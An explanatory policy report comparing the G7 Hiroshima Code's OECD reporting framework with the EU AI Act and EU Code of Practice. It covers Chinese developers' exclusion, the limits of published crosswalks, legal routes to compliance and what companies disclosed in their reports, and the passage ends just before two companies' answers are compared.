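In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to:

- assign people or teams to manage safety risks
- test their models, including by red-teaming
- protect data and infrastructure
- be more open about their models and safety practices
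- support research on the safety of advanced AI

These promises overlap with actions 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 of the Hiroshima Code. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they include no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to halt, so a company could keep them all and still release a model that its own testers considered dangerous.

Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax made stricter promises under the Seoul commitments, but according to METR, none of them had published the safety framework they promised.

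A lack of practical guidance may be part of the reason, although guidance does exist. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by a research institute under China's industry ministry, concludes that companies urgently need a systematic framework for action, partly because safety testing is difficult and defences are still exploratory. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template based mainly on the EU Code, and twelve other Seoul signatories have published frameworks.

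### Which instruments are open to a Chinese company

| Instrument | Can a company based in China take part? | Position of Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | It can follow the actions on its own initiative | No recognised way to report on them |
| Hiroshima report | No | Excluded by location |
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Three signatories, none with a published framework in METR's count |
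| AI Act | It must comply if it offers a model in the EU | Same duties as other providers |
| EU Code | Yes | None on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025 |

China endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which drew on the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. But it does not adhere to the Recommendation itself, so the endorsement does not make Chinese companies eligible to report. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Japan might be able to file a report, because the OECD looks at where the filing organisation is based. That report would reveal little, though, if the parent company trained and tested the models in China.

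Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, publishes the weights and sells access to it in both China and the EU.

- **In China,** it must complete the security assessment and registration for its public chatbot and label the output. Following TC260's framework is optional.
- **In the EU,** it must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk, because the open-source exemption does not cover them. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. It can sign the EU Code or show compliance by other means.
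- **At the OECD,** it cannot file a Hiroshima report, even if it has already prepared all the necessary information for the AI Office.

The OECD's site has reports on how American, European and Japanese companies manage risk, but because of the exclusion, readers have no report from this company to compare with them. The AI Office may know a great deal about the company's safety tests but be unable to share it.

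Chinese rules could also make European supervision harder. In version 1.0, TC260 tells companies to follow export controls when they provide models abroad, and cross-border data rules when they offer services there. If the AI Office demanded access to a model or its test data and the Chinese authorities forbade the company to provide it, the company could not obey both.

The divide is partly diplomatic. The University of Turku paper *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* explains that the EU and the United States often cooperate through the G7 and the OECD, while China prefers the United Nations, where developing countries have a larger role. Version 3.0 of China's framework also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as a place to coordinate rules and technical standards.

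Direct talks between the US and China are another possible route. After meeting President Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

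## How far can published crosswalks be trusted?

Published crosswalks are a good guide to which subjects two frameworks share, but they do not reliably show whether a company that follows one also satisfies the other. The most direct study of the Hiroshima questionnaire and EU law found that 80% of the questions concern something the EU regulates, but on the most natural reading of its results, fewer than half match the EU rules even partly. The study does not measure how much of EU law a Hiroshima report would cover.

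### The CeSIA mapping

In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU Code. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, who have links to CeSIA, reported the result that September in *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD article that gives their own views rather than the organisation's. They write that 80% of the questions refer to requirements the EU regime covers, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment".

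The word "these" most naturally means the covered questions. In that case 58% of 80%, or about 46% of all questions, align strongly or partly. If it means all questions, the overall figure is 58%. Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions, or 74 if each lettered part counts separately, which gives these approximate numbers:

| | Of 31 numbered questions | Of 74 questions and parts |
|---|---|---|
| The EU regime covers the subject | 25 | 59 |
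| Strong or partial alignment, if "these" means the covered questions | 14 or 15 | 34 |
| Covered, but without even partial alignment, on the same reading | 10 or 11 | 25 |
| Strong or partial alignment, if "these" means all questions | 18 | 43 |

On the first reading, about a third of the questionnaire counts toward the 80% even though CeSIA found less than partial alignment there.

The result also depends on whether questions or their parts are counted. Question 11, on cybersecurity, is one of 31 numbered questions but has six of the 74 parts, so counting parts raises its weight from 3% to 8%. Counting parts fits the published figure slightly better, because 25 out of 31 questions rounds to 81%, but CeSIA may have grouped the questions in some other way.

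CeSIA does not appear to have published its question-by-question table, its definitions of "strong" and "partial" or its coding rules. The 80% figure is still plausible, because ten of the 74 parts concern research, digital literacy, projects for public benefit and statistics on AI use, where the EU asks little of model providers. These ten would account for two-thirds of the 15 parts that CeSIA found the EU regime does not cover. The 58% figure is harder to judge because it depends on how much similarity the coders required to call a match "partial".

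### Coverage in one direction and the other

CeSIA measured coverage, the share of items in one text that have at least one match in another:

**coverage of A by B = items in A with a match in B ÷ all items in A**

Suppose a questionnaire has 10 questions and a law has 40 requirements. Eight of the questions each match a different requirement, and the other two match nothing.

- Coverage of the questionnaire by the law: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
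- Coverage of the law by the questionnaire: 8 ÷ 40 = 20%

Both figures come from the same eight matches. If all eight questions matched the same two requirements, the first figure would stay at 80%, but the second would fall to 5%. If one broad question matched several requirements, the second would rise. Working out the reverse figure for CeSIA's 80% therefore requires the underlying table.

Some items in the real questionnaire are matched to much more detailed rules in the EU Code. Under question 2, for example, an organisation can tick a box for "independent third-party red teaming". The EU Code has separate rules on external evaluators' independence, qualifications, access and time, and a tick doesn't show whether the red teaming met any of them.

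Ségerie and Salter mostly apply the 80% figure in the correct direction, arguing that a company can base its Hiroshima report on evidence prepared for EU compliance. The figure does not mean that a Hiroshima report covers 80% of the EU's requirements.

Measuring the reverse direction requires starting from the EU provisions. Stelling and colleagues did this when they looked for industry precedents for the safety measures in the third draft of the EU Code, but they searched company documents rather than Hiroshima reports. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for the Hiroshima questionnaire.

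### Why matching terms overstates agreement

The two regimes share much of their vocabulary because they draw on the same sources. The Hiroshima process builds on the OECD's AI Principles, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The questionnaire also names the EU Code twice as an example of a framework a company may use. But a comparison based on shared terms can miss several kinds of difference.

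Two frameworks can define the same word differently. The OECD form defines a model developer or "provider" as an organisation that designs, builds and trains AI models. Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines a provider as one that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A university laboratory that trains a model for its own experiments and never releases it meets only the OECD definition.

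A crosswalk can match provisions whose verbs differ in strength. Under action 11 of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 encourages organisations to manage the quality of their training data and suggests that suitable measures "could include transparency". Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, model providers "shall" publish a summary of their training content. Both would fit in a row called "transparency about training data". Readers who rely on summaries are even more likely to miss the difference. Brookings, for instance, describes the Hiroshima Code as guidance that "encourages" eleven actions, although the G7's wording is firmer for some of them.

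A match can also link duties of different organisations. Question 2 has a box for fundamental rights impact assessments, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires assessments with the same name. But Article 27 applies to certain deployers of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, and not to model providers as such. If a model developer ticks the box, a crosswalk may match its answer to a duty of some of its customers.

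The intended readers may differ too. An organisation answering question 2A tells the public how it decides whether to deploy a model or system. A signatory of the EU Code justifies a similar decision to the AI Office in its Safety and Security Model Report. A company would probably leave confidential test results out of the public answer but include them in the report.

Two matching answers can be backed by very unequal evidence. Under the OECD's question 21, a company can tick "Board of Directors oversight" and then describe how its governance works. An EU signatory must allocate the EU Code's four risk responsibilities and, as the European Commission notes, describe the allocation in its safety framework. A company whose board discusses AI risk only briefly each year could truthfully tick the OECD's box and still have most of the EU work to do.

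A crosswalk can easily omit the consequences of not complying. The OECD may ask an organisation for a complementary submission between its annual reports, and may remove the organisation from the public list if it does not answer in time. The European Commission can fine a model provider that refuses a request for information. A table could pair these as "requests for further information" without showing that only the Commission's request carries a financial penalty.

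Finally, one label can combine strong and partial matches. Question 9A offers a list of safeguards for the lawful use of training data:

| Box that a company can tick | Match in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| It does not unlawfully circumvent technological protection measures | Strong: signatories make nearly the same commitment for their web crawlers |
| It guards against data from sites "determined to engage in large-scale piracy" | Partial: the EU Code specifies courts and public authorities in Europe, while the form does not say who decides |
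| Its training makes only "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data | None: the phrase comes from American debates about fair use |

A coder who gives question 9A a single label has to average these boxes. If a company ticked only the third box, its answer would have no match in the EU Code, even if the coder had rated the question as strongly aligned.

A small, single-author crosswalk shows how much combining direct and partial matches can change a headline figure. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) matched 31 items from the Act to a set of controls for organisations that adopt AI. The controls met 17 items (55%) directly and 13 partly, and Saxton deliberately left one out of scope. Counting partial matches as well raises the figure to 97%. CeSIA's 34 aligned parts could similarly consist of 30 strong matches and four partial ones, or the reverse.

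### What comparisons of individual requirements find

Frameworks usually agree less when researchers compare specific requirements instead of broad principles. *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) analysed eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including China and the United States. It identified 74 different requirements, which the rulebooks applied 744 times in total.

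Only three of the 74 requirements appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two. Each requirement occurred about ten times on average, more than the number of jurisdictions, so many of the repetitions must be within the same jurisdiction. A large number of matches therefore does not show wide international agreement.

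Even the shared requirements differ in content. On data protection, some governments give people rights over their data, while others concentrate on keeping it secure. On discrimination, some let people contest an AI system's output, while others prohibit discriminatory systems. A crosswalk with one row per topic would show agreement in both cases.

These results do not directly contradict the large overlap that Habuka and Socol de la Osa found between the Hiroshima Code and the rules of G7 members, because the two studies cover different countries and compare at different levels. Habuka and Socol de la Osa checked whether national rules fit the Code's principles, and governments can support the same principle, such as transparency, with different requirements.

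The more narrowly researchers define a requirement, the fewer countries will share it. Two laws may also achieve much the same result by different means. For example, a right to contest a discriminatory decision and a ban on discriminatory systems both give companies a reason to test for bias. The 4% figure therefore probably understates how similar the rules are in practice, just as a match between broad topics overstates it. The figure also describes rules from early 2024, before the EU Code and several newer laws existed.

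The same pattern appears in tools that help companies find out what the AI Act requires of them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that such tools are better at identifying which legal category may apply than at assessing the detailed duties that follow. Most covered the Act's prohibited practices, but only half covered its article on AI literacy. The study suggests this may be because literacy concerns an organisation rather than a particular system. Much of the Hiroshima questionnaire also concerns organisations, including its questions on governance, training and incident records, so such tools would be of limited help in answering those parts.

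*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) instead leaves out voluntary texts. Its taxonomy compares instruments from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil on eleven measures, including legal status, enforcement, sanctions and stakeholder consultation. The paper warns that people who mistake voluntary guidelines for law may think they are better protected than they are, and it names the Hiroshima process as an example of a voluntary initiative.

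That warning is a good reason to record legal force in every row of a crosswalk, but a weaker reason to exclude voluntary texts, since companies need to know how their voluntary reports relate to their legal duties. Comparisons can also become outdated quickly. By the time the paper appeared, President Trump had revoked the American order and the Canadian bill had stalled.

### Crosswalks as a way to save work

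Defenders can reply that crosswalks are meant to save work, not to prove equivalence. Ségerie and Salter make this kind of argument when they describe EU compliance files as an "information base" for a Hiroshima report. For that purpose, a crosswalk only has to direct an employee to the right document. If the match is poor, the company loses perhaps an hour. The same mistake could lead to a fine if the company relied on the crosswalk to decide that it had met a legal duty.

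This is a good defence of publishing rough crosswalks, and CeSIA's mapping is probably useful in this way. But the percentage of questions covered doesn't show how much time a company saves. Suppose a company needs five minutes for each of 60 tick-box questions and three hours for each of 14 descriptive ones, for a total of 47 hours. If its EU files contain answers to all the tick-box questions but none of the descriptive ones, they cover 81% of the questions but save only five hours, or 11% of the time.

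The OECD form has an optional field in which organisations can estimate the staff time and annual cost of their compliance activities. If enough of them filled it in, researchers could compare the estimates of similar companies with and without EU compliance files. This would test the claim about saving work more directly than another count of matching questions, because a crosswalk can describe the texts accurately without showing how much material companies can reuse in practice. However, companies might interpret "compliance activities" differently.

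### What a sound crosswalk would record

NIST has published a method for making crosswalks more precise. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of mapping. The simplest, a concept crosswalk, records only that two items are related. A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. A set theory mapping records whether two items are equal, one contains the other, or they overlap. NIST developed the method for cybersecurity and privacy, but it would work equally well for AI rules.

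For the Hiroshima questionnaire and EU law, each row would also need the legal and practical details that shared terms conceal. Here is a possible entry for the box on pirate sites in question 9A:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Texts and versions | OECD questionnaire 2.0, question 9A; EU Code of July 2025, Copyright chapter |
| Relationship | Overlap |
| Legal force | An optional box on a voluntary form; a commitment by signatories of the EU Code |
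| Who acts | Mainly model and application developers; signatories that provide general-purpose models |
| Who sees the answer | The public; the AI Office, if it asks |
| Evidence | A ticked box; the sites that the company's crawlers exclude |
| If the company fails to do it | Possible removal from the OECD's list; possible action under the AI Act if the company also breaks its legal duties |
| Does EU compliance support the Hiroshima answer? | Yes, for data that the company's own crawlers collect |
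| Does the Hiroshima answer show EU compliance? | No, because the company may use a different list of sites |

The last two rows prevent readers from reversing a match by mistake. *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) turns this two-way check into a formal procedure. After recording a link from one law to another, the researcher starts again from the second law and tests whether the link's provisions, conditions and legal character still hold. Fabiano tried this on fourteen legal instruments connected with the AI Act and found six wrong article references, three inaccurate legal descriptions and one case in which two published descriptions of the same link conflicted.

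Fabiano also records the kind of link between two provisions. For example, one law may refer to another explicitly, or the two may affect the same activity without mentioning each other. Recording this distinction would be useful for the Hiroshima questionnaire, where a box that names the EU Code is an explicit reference but creates no duty. The two-way check still depends on one person's legal judgement, and Fabiano acknowledges that limited access to earlier versions of the material makes the results harder to reproduce.

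A second coder would help with judgement, provided the two work independently and publish how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If two coders each marked 80% of the questions as "covered" at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (64% both "covered" and 4% both "not covered"). Agreement of 80% would then be only 12 percentage points better than chance, out of a possible 32. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* says that consistent ratings were hard to achieve and that its researchers met regularly to resolve their differences. Such meetings improve the final table, but readers also need to know which ratings were in dispute.

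Saxton's crosswalk gives a confidence rating for each item, so readers can see which matches Saxton was less sure about. According to the crosswalk, AI helped draft the matches and Saxton reviewed them. However, the whole process took two days, and the crosswalk lists no other reviewer.

The EU uses a much stricter process when a mapping will have legal effect. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the drafters of a harmonised standard separate its binding clauses from its explanatory ones and map the standard to the legal requirements. Evaluators assess that mapping before a company can rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

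A crosswalk that only helps staff find documents would not need this much checking. Publishing the full table and the coding rules would take CeSIA much less work, and other researchers could then correct individual matches and calculate coverage in both directions.

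## Does following the Hiroshima Code count toward compliance with the EU AI Act?

Following the Hiroshima Code does not in itself count as compliance with the AI Act. A provider can submit its Hiroshima report as evidence, but it still has to persuade the European Commission that it meets each legal duty. The EU Code carries more weight because the Commission and the AI Board have found it adequate. But even a provider that fully follows the EU Code gets no presumption of conformity.

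### The legal routes to compliance

Articles 53 and 55 set the main duties of model providers and the ways providers can show that they meet them. Article 53(4) gives three options, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which has the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears, follow such a standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* shows that Article 55(2) has the same options for models with systemic risk. Article 41, which Springlex reproduces, adds common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself.

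| Route | Where it comes from | What the provider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity for the duties they cover |
| Code of practice that the Commission finds adequate | A drafting process that the AI Office organises | A recognised way to show compliance |
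| Alternative adequate means | The provider | Whatever it can persuade the Commission to accept |

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so in practice a provider chooses between the EU Code and its own means.

The Hiroshima Code is neither a harmonised standard nor a code of practice in this sense. The G7 did not write it at the Commission's request, and the Commission and the AI Board have not assessed it. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, a code of practice is a text for the "Union level" that should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and its signatories should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done. Companies that follow the Hiroshima Code report to the OECD, which says that being on its list is neither a certificate nor an endorsement.

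Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to prepare codes, but it gives companies no credit for following an international text directly.

### What a presumption of conformity adds

If a harmonised standard for protecting model weights existed and a provider fully complied with it, the Commission would have to presume that the provider had met its cybersecurity duty, even if thieves stole the weights. To find an infringement, the Commission would need evidence to the contrary. The presumption would not cover other duties, such as incident reporting, because it applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the obligations in question, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*.

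If the provider had instead followed the security commitment in the EU Code, it could present this as its way of complying, and the Commission would probably focus on whether it had kept the commitment. But following the EU Code would not create a presumption of compliance, so the Commission could still decide that measures matching the Code were too weak for this particular model.

A provider that had followed only action 6 of the Hiroshima Code would have more to prove, because it would have to describe its actual defences and argue that they provided the "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" the Act requires. The G7's call for storing weights in a suitably secure environment would give it little help with that argument.

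These differences matter most after something has gone wrong. Before then, the Commission may have no reason to question a sensible set of measures, whichever document they follow.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union amended two of the five relevant articles in 2026:

| Article | Subject | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Presumption of conformity | New request for standards that help makers of high-risk systems comply with several product laws at once |
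| 53(4) | Ways for all providers to show compliance | None |
| 55(2) | The same for models with systemic risk | None |
| 56 | Codes of practice | New procedure for assessing them |
| 101 | Fines for model providers | None |

Under the old Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board assessed codes together. The Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that involves a committee of member states, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the new version, the Commission assesses codes, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer grant them general validity. The Future of Life Institute's page shows the new paragraph directly before the old one, so readers could easily mistake the deleted power for current law.

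The change removed an ambiguity. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, which could have meant that a code needed an implementing act before anyone could rely on it. Under recital 41 of the amending regulation, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the codes' legal effect is "limited" and they do not grant a presumption of conformity. The recital cites Article 54(2) but must mean 55(2), since Article 54 is about providers' representatives in the EU. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law.

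The EU Code received its positive assessment on 1 August 2025, under the old procedure. Nothing in the new paragraph cancels that assessment.

None of these changes strengthens the case for giving the Hiroshima Code legal weight. If anything, recital 41 weakens that case, because in it EU lawmakers confirmed that even their own, much more detailed code has only a limited effect.

### An example: a Hiroshima report as "other adequate means"

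Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €800 million releases a model with systemic risk in the EU in October 2026 and refuses to sign the EU Code. When the Commission asks how it complies with the AI Act, the company sends its Hiroshima report, which uses the version 2.0 form.

A Hiroshima report is not enough on its own to show compliance. According to the European Commission, a provider that chooses means of compliance other than the EU Code must explain why they are adequate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the EU Code, as one way to do this. A Hiroshima report contains no such comparison, because the OECD form covers what an organisation does, not whether this satisfies EU law.

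Taken duty by duty, the report would help in some places and leave large gaps in others:

| Duty under the AI Act | What the report could help show | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | The company's general approach to development and testing | The model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Some capabilities, limitations and intended uses | Technical details that those companies need in order to integrate the model |
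| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Which safeguards for training data the company says it uses | That it has a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs under EU law |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Very little | The summary itself, on the AI Office's template |
| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | That the company uses methods such as external red-teaming | That it tested this model with state-of-the-art methods, and what it found |
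| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | How the company identifies risks and decides on releases | That the remaining risks of this model are acceptable |
| Incident reporting, Article 55(1)(c) | That it has a procedure | That it follows the procedure and informs the AI Office without undue delay |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Types of security measures | That they work and are adequate for this model |

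A company's Hiroshima report is most useful on governance and procedures. It is least useful where the Act requires a specific document, such as a training summary, because a description of good practice cannot replace that document. The report may also describe the whole company, while the Commission needs evidence about one model. A report written in May might not cover a model released in October.

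The company could fill many of these gaps by attaching test results, security audits and its copyright policy. It might then show compliance without signing the EU Code, because the Act does not specify which means of compliance are adequate. But the Commission would judge the attachments and the practices behind them. The Hiroshima report would serve mainly as an introduction, and the same text on the company's own website would be almost as useful.

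Using the report in this way could also expose a provider to a fine, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers that intentionally or negligently supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The OECD tells organisations to keep confidential data out of their Hiroshima reports. Leaving that data out is proper in a public report, but it could make the same text incomplete as a reply to the Commission.

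### Meta and xAI

Two large developers have had to consider alternative means of compliance. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but said other parts of the EU's rules were harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Neither company appears to have changed its position since.

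| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright duties | Alternative means | Alternative means |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | Alternative means | Can rely on the Safety and Security chapter |
| Where a Hiroshima report could help most | Risk management and security procedures | Hardly anywhere, since its gaps concern specific documents |

If Kaplan is right that parts of the EU Code go beyond the Act, a company that does not sign the Code does not have to meet those parts. For example, Meta need not follow the EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and could argue that eight days was prompt enough in a complicated case. But the Commission could disagree, and Meta would have no recognised deadline to rely on.

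Meta's published safety framework is already better evidence on risk assessment than a Hiroshima report could provide. To cover the EU code chapters it did not sign, xAI needs proper model documentation and a written copyright policy, and filling in the OECD form would produce neither.

Outsiders cannot easily check how either company has argued its case, because Articles 53(7) and 55(3) protect what providers submit, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules. The public might learn how strong a company's submission was only if the Commission took action.

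In the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission made no such promise to companies that only followed the Hiroshima Code. Full enforcement now applies to signatories and non-signatories alike, apart from the extra year for older models.

### If the Commission is not persuaded

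The company in the example would probably face further questions before a penalty. Under Article 93, which activeMind.legal reproduces in part, the AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn or recalled, which could be worse than a fine for a company whose income depends on that model.

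The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, the limit is €24 million, which is 3% of its turnover. The €15 million limit applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

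When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take account of commitments the provider made in a code of practice under Article 56 or during a structured dialogue. Article 101 does not mention commitments under other texts, so the Commission does not have to reduce a fine because a company endorsed the Hiroshima Code.

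The company could still use its Hiroshima report to argue that it had acted carefully, since the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. But if the company had written in it that it tests every model for cyber risks and then released one without such tests, the Commission could cite the report as proof that the company knew what it should have done.

It is still unclear how readily the Commission will accept alternative means of compliance. It does not appear to have published a decision accepting or rejecting any provider's approach, or to have fined a model provider. Its best-known requests for information since August 2026 went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned cyberattacks by their AI agents. Both companies had signed the EU Code and filed Hiroshima reports, so neither step prevents the Commission from questioning a provider.

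### Should the Hiroshima Code carry legal weight?

Industry groups asked early on for the future EU Code to follow the Hiroshima Code closely. Padova and Thess (2024) recommended this in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), mainly because developers work and sell worldwide. If each government writes its own rules, a company may have to design the same safety process several times, and some of the rules may contradict one another. They also argued that common rules would make it easier for European firms to expand abroad.

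Padova and Thess also warned that companies will rely on their own compliance methods if a voluntary code does not attract them. They pointed to the EU's data protection law, which had yielded only two transnational codes of conduct and six national ones in six years. Legal observers partly blamed the expensive and burdensome approval process.

The list of companies that signed the EU Code only partly supports this argument. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only one chapter. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many others signed the whole text, even though it is far more specific than the G7's, so a detailed code can still attract most leading developers.

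CCIA's paper called for alignment only "to the extent permissible under the AI Act" and did not ask the EU to accept the Hiroshima Code itself as proof of compliance. A company could go further and argue that the Commission should give at least some credit for a Hiroshima report, because the EU helped create the Hiroshima process and credit would encourage more companies to take part.

There are good reasons not to count following the Code toward compliance with the Act. The OECD does not check the substance of the reports, so companies would earn legal credit for describing themselves favourably. The G7 also left terms such as "appropriate" and "substantial risks" undefined, so a regulator could rarely show that a company had failed to follow the Code. Several of the Act's duties, such as the summary of training content, have no real equivalent among the Code's eleven actions. Better checks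 by the OECD would make the reports trustworthy but would not supply these missing duties.

Giving companies legal credit for their Hiroshima reports could make the reports less useful. At present, a company can admit in a report that a safeguard is immature with little risk to its position under EU law. If the report counted toward compliance, lawyers would have a stronger reason to remove such admissions, and other developers and the public would learn less.

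The objections are strongest against automatic credit, such as a presumption of conformity. They do not rule out considering a Hiroshima report that a provider submits with proper evidence, which the Act already allows the Commission to do. CCIA's goal of common rules does not depend on legal credit either. The AI Office can continue to draw on the G7's work when it revises the EU Code, and Article 56(8) requires it to encourage revisions where appropriate. Companies would then benefit from the alignment by following a text that the Commission has assessed.

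## What have companies disclosed in their Hiroshima reports?

In their Hiroshima reports, companies have mostly described procedures, such as who is responsible for risk, what kinds of tests they run and which policies they follow. They have rarely published results that show how well these procedures work. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire has made the answers easier to compare, but a company can still complete it without naming any of the risks it faces.

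### Who has filed

The OECD publicly lists 25 reports from 2025, 31 that it published together on 2 October 2026 and four from November 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 have reported again under version 2.0, counting what appears to be Google's report.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Filed |
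| Google | Yes | Apparently filed |
| Cohere | No | Filed |
| Amazon | Yes | Pledged but not filed |
| Mistral AI | No | Pledged but not filed |
| Meta, xAI | No | Neither pledged nor filed |

Meta and xAI, the two large developers that declined to sign all or part of the EU Code, are eligible to report because they are American companies. Chinese developers are not eligible.

Pledges have been a poor predictor of which organisations would file reports. In May 2026 the OECD named about 55 organisations that had pledged to file a report under version 2.0, but only about 20 of them had done so six months later. Capgemini, SoftBank and Zalando are among those that have not filed. Those organisations can still be included in the next analysis, because the OECD has moved its cut-off from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. About 14 organisations, including Anthropic, filed without being on the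 pledge list.

Nine of the 31 reports published in October came from France, which had none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so promotion by the host country probably explains part of the increase. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, similarly supplied nine of the 25 reports in 2025.

Some developers also cannot take part because of where they are based, even though their governments support the process. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries where this applies, though three are EU members whose organisations may qualify after all. The 13 include the United Arab Emirates, home of G42, which has published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments.

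### What three studies found in the first reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 OECD paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito, summarised the practices in the first 20 reports. Many organisations described red-teaming and AI tools that help them understand how their models behave (OECD, 2025). Larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller ones focused on specific risks and informed their clients through contracts. These contracts are usually private, so the public reports show only part of what small firms disclose.

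Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noticed that the same 20 reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form. Hersey also noticed that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. Some companies therefore reported to the OECD using work they had already done with EU law in mind.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, most of them Japanese and four American, and then held a consultation meeting. The organisations gave varied reasons for taking part and expressed concern about the trade-off between flexible and standardised questions. The researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports met objections. The OECD and Tokyo studies both relied on organisations that had chosen to report, so neither could show why others had not.

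For a Brookings study, Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people from companies and civil society, as well as some who had helped design the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the survey does not represent the whole AI field. Even in this relatively well-connected group, about half knew of the framework but not in detail.

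The reports they read ranged from 9 to 60 pages, with a median of 17.5 based on the page counts in their annex. Microsoft's was the longest, and Anthropic's, at 10 pages, was among the shortest. Length was a poor measure of content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service provider, filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

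Differences in viewpoint made comparison harder still:

- **Subject:** 13 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model.
- **Role:** 8 wrote mainly as developers and 6 as deployers, while the other 10 took a mixed or different approach.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers of AI software. One describes the ethics committee that oversees all its products, and the other describes how it tested a single model. The hospital cannot tell from these answers whether the first supplier tests its models less or the second has weaker oversight.

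Bogen and colleagues also found most answers too general to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The answers were general partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something. A company could confirm that it had a privacy policy, for example, without explaining how it removed personal details from its training data.

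The study's most surprising finding is that some developers of large models gave less specific information than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already published, even though these developers face the most public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten contributors joined Amazon's cloud business before publication. These ties do not seem to have softened the study's criticism much, since it applies to companies like these.

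### Two answers to the same question

The first question in Version 1 was how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk. Microsoft and Anthropic both filed their answers on 15 April 2025.

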